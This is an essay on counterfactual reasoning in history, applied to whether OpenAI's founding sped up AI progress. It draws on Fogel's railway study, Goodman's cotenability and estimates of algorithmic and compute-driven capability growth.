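The order is a judgment. Having OpenAI stop scaling at GPT-2 is a larger change than it may seem, even though it alters only one company's decision, because the company's leaders believed they had to scale up and would not have stopped by choice. In emails that OpenAI has published, Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote in July 2017 that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year. Sam Altman, the chief executive, recalls in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that after the 2017 results "we knew we needed to scale up" with massive computing power.

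A claim that begins "if OpenAI's leaders had decided in 2019 not to train anything much larger than GPT-2" has a weaker antecedent than it seems to, because it requires a group of researchers to abandon their central belief. A better version would suppose that they couldn't afford a larger model. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and it is easier to imagine an investor saying no than that change of mind. Either change removes GPT-3, so the rest of the claim can stay the same.

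Levy's corollary also applies to OpenAI's early years. Altman describes "a deeply uncertain start" and success "against all reasonable odds". If that is right, the actual outcome was improbable, and a world in which OpenAI fails early is an excellent rewrite. However, a chief executive's anniversary essay is poor evidence about odds. OpenAI was hardly a hopeless venture, since its backers had announced pledges of $1 billion at the start.

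Early failure is still easier to defend than a world in which nobody founds OpenAI, because the founders had a strong motive. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's view that Musk, Altman and Sutskever set up OpenAI because they did not trust Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, with the power that AGI would bring. Kokotajlo joined years later, so his account is second-hand, but it fits a February 2016 email in which Musk worried that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year. People with that much fear and money would probably have tried something. To remove OpenAI altogether, a historian has to keep the founders from working together or remove their fear, and removing their fear means changing DeepMind.

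### Four near misses

The best rewrites begin at a moment when somebody nearly did something else. The short history of AI companies has at least four candidates.

While Google was negotiating to buy DeepMind in 2013, Musk tried to talk Hassabis out of it. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he said, meaning Google's co-founder Larry Page. Business Insider, drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, adds that Musk and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. Google announced its purchase in 2014, for $500 million. The rival bid never reached DeepMind's board, which would have had to approve it. Ferguson could accept this alternative, since accounts of it survive, but it did not lose narrowly.

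A counterfactual could remove OpenAI by letting Musk's failed bid for DeepMind succeed, since he would have had less reason to start a rival to a company he owned. But DeepMind would then also lack Google's money and computers, so if AI progressed more slowly, the absence of OpenAI might not be the reason.

The dispute over control of OpenAI came closer to ending differently. By the summer of 2017 the founders had realised that donations would not pay for the computers they wanted, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. Musk asked for majority ownership and control. Sutskever and another founder, Greg Brockman, objected that this could give one person control over AGI, and the talks broke down that September. Musk later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and left the board in February 2018. The people who could have accepted Musk's terms negotiated over them,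 but they objected on principle, so they probably did not come very close to agreeing.

This near miss suits questions about who controls AI better than questions about how fast it develops. An OpenAI run by Musk would presumably have scaled up too, since Musk thought competing with Google would take billions of dollars a year.

The record is thinner for the release of ChatGPT. Altman writes that OpenAI's strategy of putting early versions of its technology into the world was "quite controversial at the time". He does not name the opponents or say that anyone proposed withholding ChatGPT, and controversy over a general strategy is weak evidence that one release nearly did not happen. Given that strategy, a history in which OpenAI never releases a chatbot requires a fairly large change to the record. Delaying the release by some months requires only a small one, particularly since many employees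 barely noticed the launch and would be unlikely to have fought to keep its date.

The last candidate is the only one in which the alternative happened for a while. On 17 November 2023 four members of OpenAI's board, including Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman had an agreement to return. Capoccia and Kelemen want historians to consider junctures like this, in which a great deal could have changed but the old arrangement came back.

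The antecedent "the dismissal stands" is inexact because it covers two different histories. If the employees had accepted the decision, OpenAI might have continued under more cautious management. If they had carried out their threat to leave, most of its researchers would have moved to a much larger company with fewer restrictions on what it could do with their work. The first history requires hundreds of people to behave differently, while the second requires only that the board refuse to give in. Anyone who thinks the board could have made AI safer by holding firm needs to say which history they mean.

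These cases give little support to the verdict that founding OpenAI was a mistake. The dismissal came eight months after the release of GPT-4, too late to explain how AI development reached that point. The release of ChatGPT and the dispute with Musk could happen only once the company existed. Only the DeepMind bid predates 2015, and it is the one that the decision-makers never considered.

### The quiet timeline as a miracle counterfactual

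*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, the story in which AI spreads through back offices without anyone worrying about it, begins from a far larger change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who began warning about superintelligence long before most researchers took it seriously, never talks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to Hassabis or to Altman. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, never become worried. With the general indifference to AGI, the absence of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the licensing of ASML's technology, there are at least eight changes.

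Eight is probably too high a count, because some of the changes would cause others. If fear of DeepMind led to OpenAI, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, then DeepMind's failure to raise its first money might remove all three companies. Some critics blame Yudkowsky for helping DeepMind get started, and if they are right, a single missed conversation might be enough.

No such accident would have stopped everyone from taking AGI seriously. The mathematician I. J. Good was writing about machines that could design better machines in 1965, long before Yudkowsky, and Hinton and Russell could have become worried without Yudkowsky's influence. The essay offers no mechanism that would have prevented this. As with the democratic Soviet Union, whatever produced this change would have altered much else, in this case about computer science and perhaps science fiction.

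The essay is therefore best treated as a miracle counterfactual, which starts from a change that could not realistically have happened and is used to explore a theory rather than to explain a particular event. Lebow puts Mueller's world without nuclear weapons in the same class. Removing the bomb would mean rewriting a century of science and politics, although smaller changes could plausibly have altered when it arrived. Miracle counterfactuals do not have to meet most of the usual criteria. Similarly, epidemiologists give HIV an invented infection rate to see which treatments would then matter most, and the fact that the real rate is different does not invalidate the exercise.

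Levy allows that someone could use even the counterfactual of a democratic Soviet Union to examine the theory that a world with two superpowers is inherently unstable. The theory in the quiet timeline is that commercial incentives are enough to produce AGI, even if nobody is trying to build it. Companies in the story adopt language models simply to save money. Hobbyists then discover that much larger models trained on much more data work better, and the big firms quietly copy them.

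Readers can use this story to find out what they believe. Someone who finds every step natural thinks that incentives are sufficient, and should doubt that the AI safety movement brought AGI forward by very much. Someone who finds the hobbyists implausible probably thinks that a few organisations' early conviction about scaling made a real difference. The author admits that the story isn't evidence about what would have happened, and readers' reactions to it aren't either. But two people can compare their reactions to find out where they disagree.

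The essay cannot show what would have happened if the only change had been that Yudkowsky never met Hassabis. Hinton, Russell and everyone else who was worried about AI would still have been there, and somebody else might well have made the same introductions or given the same warnings.

### Too much or too little

Schroeder doubts that the minimal-rewrite rule can produce anything worth knowing. He argues that a major change alters so much that nobody can calculate the results, while a minor one alters too little to explain why history went as it did. His examples come from Napoleon's war of 1798 to 1801. Napoleon could easily have died in it, and no amount of research could establish what Europe would then have looked like. He could also easily have lost the battle of Marengo in June 1800, and avoided defeat only because a subordinate disobeyed orders. The evidence is good enough to show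 that losing the battle would have changed very little.

The antecedents in the table seem to confirm this. A world without DeepMind lacks its research, its effect on Google's plans and much of the reason for founding OpenAI, and by 2020 that world could have developed in almost any way. A six-month delay to ChatGPT is much easier to think through, but perhaps only because so little depends on it.

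Levy replies that Schroeder underestimates what small events can do, and points to Sarajevo and the 2000 election. Both examples are disputed. Schroeder thinks war had become unavoidable by 1914, while Lebow thinks the danger would have passed by 1917. Harvey's work suggests that Gore would also have invaded Iraq. A study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken gives Levy better evidence that at least some small changes have large effects. They treated whether an assassination attempt succeeded as nearly a matter of luck, and found that successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of changes in a country's institutions, while failed ones did not.

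Levy also points out that finding no effect from a small change is still informative. If AI would have followed much the same course with ChatGPT delayed by six months, the people who praise or blame OpenAI for that release give it too much weight. Asking whether an antecedent is minimal can also reveal something new. For example, the decision to stop at GPT-2 no longer looks like a free choice once one reads what the leaders had written two years earlier.

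Schroeder's own notes contain a case that avoids the dilemma. He thinks a French victory at Waterloo could not have saved Napoleon, because the allied armies were overwhelmingly stronger. But it would have prolonged the war and almost certainly destroyed the peace settlement just concluded at Vienna, leaving Europe with a harsher and less stable one. Changing the outcome of this one battle has a result that is both important and possible to estimate. The best antecedents for AI would likewise leave most of the surrounding forces unchanged and have one consequence that clearly depends on the event.

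Capoccia and Kelemen offer a way of thinking about which events those are. They score a juncture partly by how far it raised the probability of the outcome, from P₁ before to P₂ after, and how close to certain it left that outcome:

(P₂ − P₁) / (1 − ln P₂).

A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.33, and one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05. The full measure also gives more weight to brief junctures with long-lasting effects. Capoccia and Kelemen do not expect historians to calculate such scores, but the same reasoning limits how much some near misses in AI could have mattered. If a commercial race to build large models was already 90% likely by November 2022, the decision to release ChatGPT could have added at most ten percentage points, even if it nearly went the other way. Decisions made before 2016 could have added much more, but there is less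 evidence about how close they came to going the other way.

The rule also has a bias. The historian Francis Gavin, whose concerns Elman and colleagues summarise, fears that counterfactual methods draw scholars towards accidents and individuals, because these are easier to change in a thought experiment than deep structural causes. It is easy to imagine Altman losing a job or Musk winning an argument, but a world in which computing stayed as expensive as it was in 2012 has no plausible starting point. Yet anyone who claims that OpenAI mattered more than cheap computing needs that world for comparison, so they will have to use a miracle counterfactual for half of their argument.

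## Keeping the supporting assumptions consistent with each other

If Al Gore had become president in 2000, the country would also have had different senior officials, and Congress would have had a different relationship with the White House. Anyone who asks whether Gore would have invaded Iraq has to decide what effect each change would have had. These decisions supply the connecting principles, which Levy wants authors to state openly and check for consistency with the antecedent and each other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this consistency cotenability.

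### Goodman's match

The earlier claim that a match would have lit if someone had struck it relies on the match's dryness and on the law that dry, well-made matches light when struck in air. Goodman asked which facts the speaker may carry over from the real world. The speaker must drop the fact that nobody struck the match, because it contradicts the antecedent. It seems natural to keep every fact that does not contradict it.

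That rule allows too much. In the real world the match did not light, and this is compatible with striking it, since a struck match sometimes fails. By the same law, a well-made match that stays unlit when struck in air cannot be dry. So if we keep the fact that the match did not light and drop the assumption that it was dry, we seem to prove that it would have been damp if someone had struck it. Chateaubriand (2011) explains that the law supports this absurd conclusion just as well as the sensible one, that the match would have lit.

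Goodman's diagnosis was that the match's failure to light is compatible with the striking but would not have survived it. He therefore asked for more than compatibility. An antecedent A is cotenable with a supporting fact P if the following counterfactual is false:

If A were true, P would not be true.

The definition is circular because it explains one counterfactual in terms of another. To learn whether the match would have lit, we must already know whether it would have stayed unlit. Logic alone therefore can't settle which facts are cotenable, and the author has to judge which ones would have survived the change.

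Timing helps with that judgment. The match was dry before anyone could have struck it, and its failure to light came afterwards. Similarly, someone who imagines that nobody founded OpenAI in December 2015 can usually keep what was already true by then, such as Google's wealth, but has to argue for anything later. Google hurried Bard out in response to ChatGPT, so without ChatGPT, Bard's release date would probably have been different, just as the match would have lit if struck. The fact that Google opened Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's release is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT made little difference.

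### Railways and early cars

The standard example of a failure comes from the economist Robert Fogel's 1964 book on American railways. Historians had treated railways as indispensable to the country's growth. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001) quotes Fogel's reply that they had implicitly assumed the nineteenth-century economy had no effective alternative to them. He concluded that without railways, Americans would have reached the income per head they actually had on 1 January 1890 by 31 March of that year.

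According to National Review, Fogel suggested that without railways the combustion engine would probably have developed much faster and could have replaced the horse-drawn wagon. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that this undermines the assumption that there were no railways. If demand for cheap transport would have led inventors to develop cars sooner, it would also have led somebody to invent the railway. Levy's version of the objection is that the technology behind the car would also have made railways possible. The one exception he allows is that laws, financial regulations or political pressure might have blocked only railways. But then anyone proposing this has to explain who wanted railways blocked and why they would have left cars alone.

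Economic historians disagreed little with Elster in principle, according to *Counterfactuals and the new economic history* (1980). His objection did not refute Fogel's conclusion. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* quotes Tetlock and Belkin as saying that Elster showed only that one supporting argument made no sense.

Fogel's estimates do not depend on the assumption that cars would have arrived early. The economic historian Lance Davis reports that Fogel measured the "social saving" from railways, meaning the extra cost of moving the same goods without them. For farm products moving between regions, the saving was 0.6% of national product, with no allowance for improvements in other transport. Within regions it was 1.8% to 2.8%, depending on the method, and 1.0% to 1.2% after Fogel allowed for additional canals and better roads. Canals and roads are older than railways, so assuming that Americans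 would have built more of them does not require a theory of invention that also predicts the railway.

An earlier article, Fogel's *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), sets out the method. Moving wheat from Chicago to New York cost 0.523 cents per ton-mile by rail and 0.139 cents by water. On freight rates alone, moving the country's wheat, corn, beef and pork between regions by water would have been about $38 million a year cheaper. Fogel then added the costs those rates left out. Boats were slow, and the water routes closed for five months of the year, so he assumed merchants would have stored an extra half-year of shipments, costing about $48 million a year.

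Even this calculation has cotenability problems. Boats in 1890 competed with trains, which may have kept the price of water transport down, so the rate might have been higher than 0.139 cents without railways. Fogel also kept the same places trading with each other, although people would almost certainly have adjusted. An unrealistic assumption does little harm when its author knows that it works against the conclusion, and Davis counts this one in Fogel's favour because it makes the world without railways look worse than it would have been.

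A cotenable assumption can still be wrong. Fogel thought a small extension of the canals could have brought all the lost farmland back into production. Donaldson and Hornbeck, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, later estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 64%, and that feasible new waterways would have offset only 13% of the loss.

### Where OpenAI's people and money would have gone

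Elster's objection applies to some of OpenAI's defenders. They argue that without OpenAI, someone else would soon have built much the same thing, because the ideas, talent and money were all available by 2015. But conditions that favourable should have produced OpenAI too. The defenders need to suppose an obstacle that would have stopped only OpenAI's founders, such as a quarrel between Musk and Altman. Critics instead have to explain why the same ideas, talent and money would not have come together elsewhere.

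Most of the researchers could have worked elsewhere. Sutskever, the first research director, came from Google, which tried to keep him. Dario Amodei, who led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, had been at the Chinese company Baidu and then at Google. Karpathy and several other founding researchers were at or near the end of their doctorates, and any large laboratory would have been glad to hire them. Ian Goodfellow, a well-known researcher, left Google for OpenAI in 2016 and returned about a year later. It is less clear where Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT paper, would have worked. Radford had no doctorate and came from a small start-up, and a bigger employer might have offered less freedom or no job.

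Some of OpenAI's early researchers believed in scaling before they joined. In 2014, while still at Google, Sutskever told a conference that a very large neural network trained on enough data was bound to succeed. Amodei traces the same conviction to his work on speech recognition at Baidu. If they keep this belief in a world without OpenAI, Google probably employs two of its strongest advocates, as well as the inventors of the transformer, and has far more computers than OpenAI could afford. It is then hard to argue that nobody bets on scaling for years. If they lose the belief, the antecedent must include a second change. It requires both that nobody founds OpenAI and that these researchers change their minds about a central question in their field.

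Critics can stay consistent by assuming that the researchers kept their belief but lacked the means to act on it. A large company may divide its computers among hundreds of people with their own projects, and perhaps no manager at Google would have given one team enough computers to train GPT-3. On this account, OpenAI's contribution was to spend a great deal of money acting on what a few people believed. I see no contradiction in that, but it is a narrower claim than the original and depends on how Google made decisions. Parallel work at other laboratories can help test that assumption.

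Without OpenAI, its funders could also have spent their money elsewhere. The backers OpenAI named in December 2015 included Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business. By OpenAI's later accounts, donors gave well under a fifth of the $1 billion pledged. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, granted OpenAI $30 million, which it would presumably have spent on other safety work. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 mattered much more. In an internal email from that June, which became public in an antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer worried that the company was years behind Google in AI. Microsoft would still have had that worry without OpenAI, and might have spent the money on its own large models. A counterfactual history in which the money isn't spent on AI has to remove the fear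 of Google, which was also a reason for founding OpenAI.

Critics could instead follow Fogel and choose an unrealistic assumption on purpose. If they assume that OpenAI's people and money vanish, the resulting delay is probably the longest that the company's absence could have caused. A maximum of one year would weaken the critics' case, but if the maximum were seven years, they could conclude only that the real delay would probably be shorter than that.

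### Safety research and the charter

Critics often add that a slower history would have given safety researchers more time. This assumes that the researchers would have used the extra years about as well as the real ones, but much of the money for their work and interest in it followed the models that the critics have removed from the history. The British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers, exists because people left OpenAI to found it.

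Fewer people worked on safety before language models, which is another reason to count a year of that research as less than a full year. If 70% of today's safety effort exists only because of the models, delaying both the models and AGI by four years adds four years at 30% of today's effort, or only 1.2 years of work at today's level. The share is certainly below 100%, since Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and Musk gave $10 million for safety research in January 2015, months before OpenAI existed. A critic might also argue that a small field with no deadline would have done better work. That is consistent with the other assumptions but needs its own evidence.

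A different conflict arises when people say that any company would have released ChatGPT and also that OpenAI's charter shaped the field. If commercial incentives were so strong that one company would have behaved much like another, one company's ideals are unlikely to have changed what happened. The commenter who guessed three to seven years came close to holding both views, giving OpenAI no credit for its products but some for its charter.

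Both assumptions can be true if they concern different decisions. Most companies would sell an impressive product because it pays, whereas promising to help a competitor, as the charter does, could be very expensive. But anyone who makes this distinction has to apply it when assigning blame as well. If incentives would have made any company release a chatbot, they would probably have made any company race afterwards, and OpenAI deserves less blame for the race. It is also doubtful that any company would have released one, given that Google held PaLM back.

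The table sets these assumptions against the antecedent "nobody founds OpenAI."

| Assumption | What it requires | Does it undercut the antecedent? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else soon founds a similar laboratory | Ideas, talent and money that were ready by 2015 | Yes, unless an accident stops only these founders |
| Nobody else bets on scaling for years | Researchers who lose their belief, or who keep it and lack computers | Losing the belief enlarges the antecedent; lacking computers does not |
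| The money stays out of large models | Donors and a Microsoft that do not fear Google | Largely, since that fear helped to create OpenAI |
| Safety researchers use the extra years as well as the real ones | Funding and interest that arrive without the models | No, but it conflicts with the delay |
| Any company would have released ChatGPT, and the charter shaped the field | Incentives that settle some decisions and leave others open | No, but the two claims conflict if they cover the same decisions |

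### Removing something without explaining how

Virmajoki thinks Tetlock and Belkin ask too much by requiring the connecting principles to be consistent with the antecedent. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* gives the example of bacteria that double every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 instead of 4,000, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. This claim is clear, even though the doubling rule that supports it also makes the 8,000 impossible. Similarly, we can say that a car crash at 40 kilometres an hour would have hurt nobody without supposing that different laws of physics slowed the car.

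The philosopher David Lewis had suggested in 1973 that we imagine the smallest miracle that would make the antecedent true and then let the laws of nature take over. James Woodward, another philosopher, replaced the miracle with a "surgical" intervention, which changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. A barometer shows why this matters. A falling needle usually precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not bring one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl expressed the difference in mathematics. Pearl writes do(B = low) for setting the barometer B to a low reading by hand, which cuts the link from air pressure to the needle and leaves the rest of the model alone. Then

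P(storm | B = low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(B = low)) = P(storm).

Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, applies this to history. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight and confirmed Einstein's prediction. To ask what would have followed without the measurement, we can imagine that clouds hid the stars. Elster required that an antecedent "be capable of insertion into the real past." Virmajoki answers that this requirement replaces the original question with one about the most likely circumstances in which the antecedent would have come true, and those circumstances may have effects of their own.

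This answer works well for single decisions. Someone who asks what would have happened in the winter of 2022 if OpenAI had held back ChatGPT can stipulate that it did, without needing to explain why Altman decided differently or worry that a more cautious Altman would have run the company differently in 2019. The same goes for Microsoft refusing to invest in 2019. The likelihood of such a decision is a separate question.

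Removing a whole organisation takes more than one intervention, unlike changing the number of bacteria, after which the rule of doubling still holds. If we remove OpenAI in December 2015, the fear of Google, the talent and the money remain, and they might produce something very like OpenAI in 2016. To keep it out of history until 2022, we would have to intervene again whenever somebody tried to start something similar. Fogel's early cars have the same problem, since someone would have to keep preventing the railway for decades.

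We also have to specify what takes the organisation's place. Virmajoki objects to antecedents of the form "if this had not occurred" because they leave open what happened instead, and "nobody founds OpenAI" has that form. We have to decide where Sutskever works in 2016 and what Musk does with the money. Whatever we choose, they may affect AI progress in ways unrelated to what OpenAI would have done, so the intervention is no longer surgical. We could hold all such effects fixed, but *Squeezing Water out of Stones* concedes that the more we fix, the harder it becomes to find evidence from real cases.

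An author can still spell out a complete replacement, such as one in which Musk and Altman quarrel in 2015, Sutskever and Amodei stay at Google, and nobody raises comparable money for a new laboratory before 2020. This antecedent is legitimate, and the date of the first GPT-3-level model then depends mostly on what Google would have let Sutskever and Amodei do.

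## Testing the causal link against theories and measurements of AI progress

An account of what Google would have let Sutskever and Amodei do can be internally consistent and still be wrong about how AI progress works. Two more of Tetlock and Belkin's criteria, theoretical and statistical consistency, require the connecting principles to fit what is already known about AI progress.

Theory matters more in counterfactual history than in ordinary history. Historians can trace a real event through documents, but no documents exist for what happens after a counterfactual diverges from real history. Levy argues that only a theory can then rule anything out. He cites Edgar Kiser and Margaret Levi, who warn that without a theory, the number of possible counterfactuals is "practically infinite".

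Statistics can help a lot when there are enough similar cases. American football analysts can use records of many games to estimate a team's chance of winning at any moment, which gives a solid basis to claims like "they would have won if they had held on to that pass". The psychologist Robyn Dawes wanted every counterfactual to rest on some kind of statistical evidence. Levy's looser test allows generalizations that hold only under certain conditions, and different theories for different links in the causal chain, as long as each is well established in its own field and they don't contradict one another.

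The claim about OpenAI needs that latitude. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a language model's accuracy from its size, data and computation, and they are almost as dependable as football statistics. They give a good idea of how capable a model trained with GPT-3's budget would have been, whoever trained it, but they don't predict when another company would have agreed to pay for one.

### Two theories, two histories

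Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought would produce counterfactuals that support its own views. Requiring theoretical consistency can't prevent this, because each school checks its counterfactuals against the theory it already accepts. Someone who thinks threats deter aggressors will say that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler in 1938, while someone who thinks threats provoke them will say that it would have made war come sooner. Levy notes that scholars who stress accident and scholars who stress social forces often reach opposite conclusions about the same case.

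The commenter who guessed three to seven years set out two such theories for AI and called both false. In the first, only the price of computation matters, and AGI arrives when that price falls low enough, so OpenAI cannot change the date.

In the second theory, the price of computation is irrelevant, and the world has to take a series of steps roughly in order. The commenter's examples were the transformer, RLHF, the Chinchilla scaling laws (DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to divide computation between a larger model and more data) and the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Under this theory, OpenAI brought AGI forward by taking one of these steps early and by drawing attention to transformers. The commenter's unfavourable verdict depends on this theory being closer to the truth than the first.

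GPT-3 is an odd item on a list of insights because its design was nearly the same as GPT-2's, and most of what was new was the amount of computation OpenAI paid for. Chips can be cheap and ideas available for years before anyone combines them at scale. Neither theory includes willingness to spend as a factor, though it may have been OpenAI's main contribution.

### What the measurements support

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. To measure it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests. They then related each model's capability C to the computation F that went into training it:

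C = k ln F + b.

Here k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is the quality of the model's methods. Models in the same family share their methods, so we can estimate k from the differences within a family. The average k across three families of Meta's LLaMA models was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of about six, or e^(0.297/0.168).

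These figures also allow a rough test of the commenter's theories. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so better methods supplied 54% of the growth (0.297/0.55). More computation ought to explain the rest. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. Growth by a factor of 4.5 would add 0.25 units a year (0.168 × ln 4.5), which brings the total to almost exactly 0.55 when added to the 0.297 from better methods.

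Cheaper chips explain only 0.05 of those 0.25 units. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the performance of graphics chips per dollar grew 32% a year, doubling about every two and a half years. Most of the rest came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer.

| Source of growth in capability | Units a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods | 0.30 | 54% |
| More spending on computation, and longer training | 0.20 | 37% |
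| Cheaper chips | 0.05 | 9% |

By this estimate, the theory that AGI's arrival depends only on falling chip prices explains about a tenth of recent progress. The rest depended on what researchers discovered and what companies chose to buy, and a single laboratory can in principle influence both.

The split is very uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. One LLaMA family alone implies that methods improve fourfold a year, another implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50. The share due to better methods could be from under a fifth to about nine-tenths. Ho and colleagues also found a faster rate, about ninefold a year, when they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models.

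Other estimates are further apart. A 2024 paper by a partly overlapping team put the rate at about threefold a year for training on text between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, by comparing the computation that later models need to match earlier ones. One objection is that this result relies on a few models, such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for weaker methods by using more computation, so almost any successor looks efficient by comparison. The higher estimate also describes followers who already knew that the capability was achievable. Without OpenAI, they often would not have known.

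Anthropic's own figures are stronger evidence for the role of insights. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, one laboratory's methods can put it noticeably ahead, and its absence would matter more than if only the size of the budget counted.

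Anthropic's figures are for 2026, but judging a counterfactual about OpenAI's founding depends on the balance between computation and insights from 2015 to 2022. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 owed far more to computation than to new methods. Using Anthropic's figures to show that insights determined the pace of progress in 2020 would apply a statistical generalization outside the period it came from.

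Insights also depend on computation, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But Peter Barnett's 2025 study *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 innovations behind two leading models and estimates that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. Small laboratories could therefore have found many of these improvements, even without enough computation to train the models that used them.

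### A few large innovations or many small ones

One laboratory's share of AI progress also depends on whether that progress came from many small improvements or a few large ones. If there were hundreds of small improvements, its share is probably close to its share of the field's good researchers, but if there were only a few large ones, it may have contributed almost nothing or almost everything.

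Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), looked for the innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main ones from small models and measured how much worse the models became. Together these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature added less than another tenfold, so over 99% of the total remained unexplained. They then compared transformers with the designs that transformers replaced, at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. When they extrapolated to large models, this advantage accounted for most of the 6,930-fold gain they could explain in total.

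This supports the view that a few large innovations matter most, but it doesn't help OpenAI's critics much. The transformer came from Google, so it would still exist without OpenAI. Of the commenter's other examples, Chinchilla came from DeepMind, and OpenAI developed RLHF together with DeepMind. OpenAI's contribution was therefore half of RLHF and the decision to scale.

That decision could still have been very valuable. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates why with invented numbers. A new design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If nobody trains a large model, the design looks like a minor improvement. Google invented the transformer, but much of its value appeared only when somebody paid to train large versions of it. The result can't be divided into one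 share for Google's idea and another for OpenAI's money, because the effect of each depended on the other.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) gives the company's current view that the field's many techniques are mostly ways to harness one simple process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If that is right, the important step was to take this process seriously. A critic of OpenAI will say that the company took this step years before anyone else would have, and a defender will say that others would soon have noticed a process this simple.

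The clearest recent case of a large innovation is training models to reason at length before they answer, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the approaches that succeed are strengthened. The gains can be large even when a model is no better at predicting text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, against 137 for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text.

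nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with entries up to late 2026, separates the trends by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suspects that both jumps come from the same innovation and that Anthropic simply got there later. The data are sparse, and others credit Anthropic's jump to AI agents that help with its research. If nostalgebraist is right, a large innovation took about a year to have its full effect at a strong rival that already knew it was possible. Without o1 to copy, Anthropic might have needed longer.

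Ho and colleagues' data point towards smaller gaps. In late 2025 the ten best models, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or about four months of progress. But laboratories can be close because they copy one another quickly, and a world without OpenAI has one fewer laboratory to copy. Laboratories also keep secrets from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks it knows useful things that its rivals have not yet worked out.

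### Illustration 1: a laboratory that supplied a share of progress

If progress consists of many small improvements, a simple formula turns a laboratory's share into a delay. Suppose the laboratory supplied a fraction f of all progress over T years and nobody replaced it. Everyone else made 1 − f of the progress in that time, so they would need T/(1 − f) years to make all of it. The delay is

T/(1 − f) − T = Tf/(1 − f).

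Seven years passed between the founding of OpenAI and the release of ChatGPT, so T is 7.

| OpenAI's share of progress, f | Delay to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years |
| 30% | 3 years |
| 50% | 7 years |

The guess of three to seven years therefore implies that OpenAI supplied 30% to 50% of the world's progress towards ChatGPT. Few people who repeat the guess would put the share that high if asked directly.

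It isn't absurd, though. Suppose that the split given earlier between methods, spending and chips also held before 2022, and that OpenAI was responsible for a fifth of the improvement in methods and half of the growth in spending. Then f is 0.2 × 54% + 0.5 × 37%, or about 29%, and the delay is just under three years. If OpenAI was responsible for only a tenth of each, f is 9% and the delay is about eight months. Most of the difference comes from the share of spending, which can't be determined from studies of algorithms.

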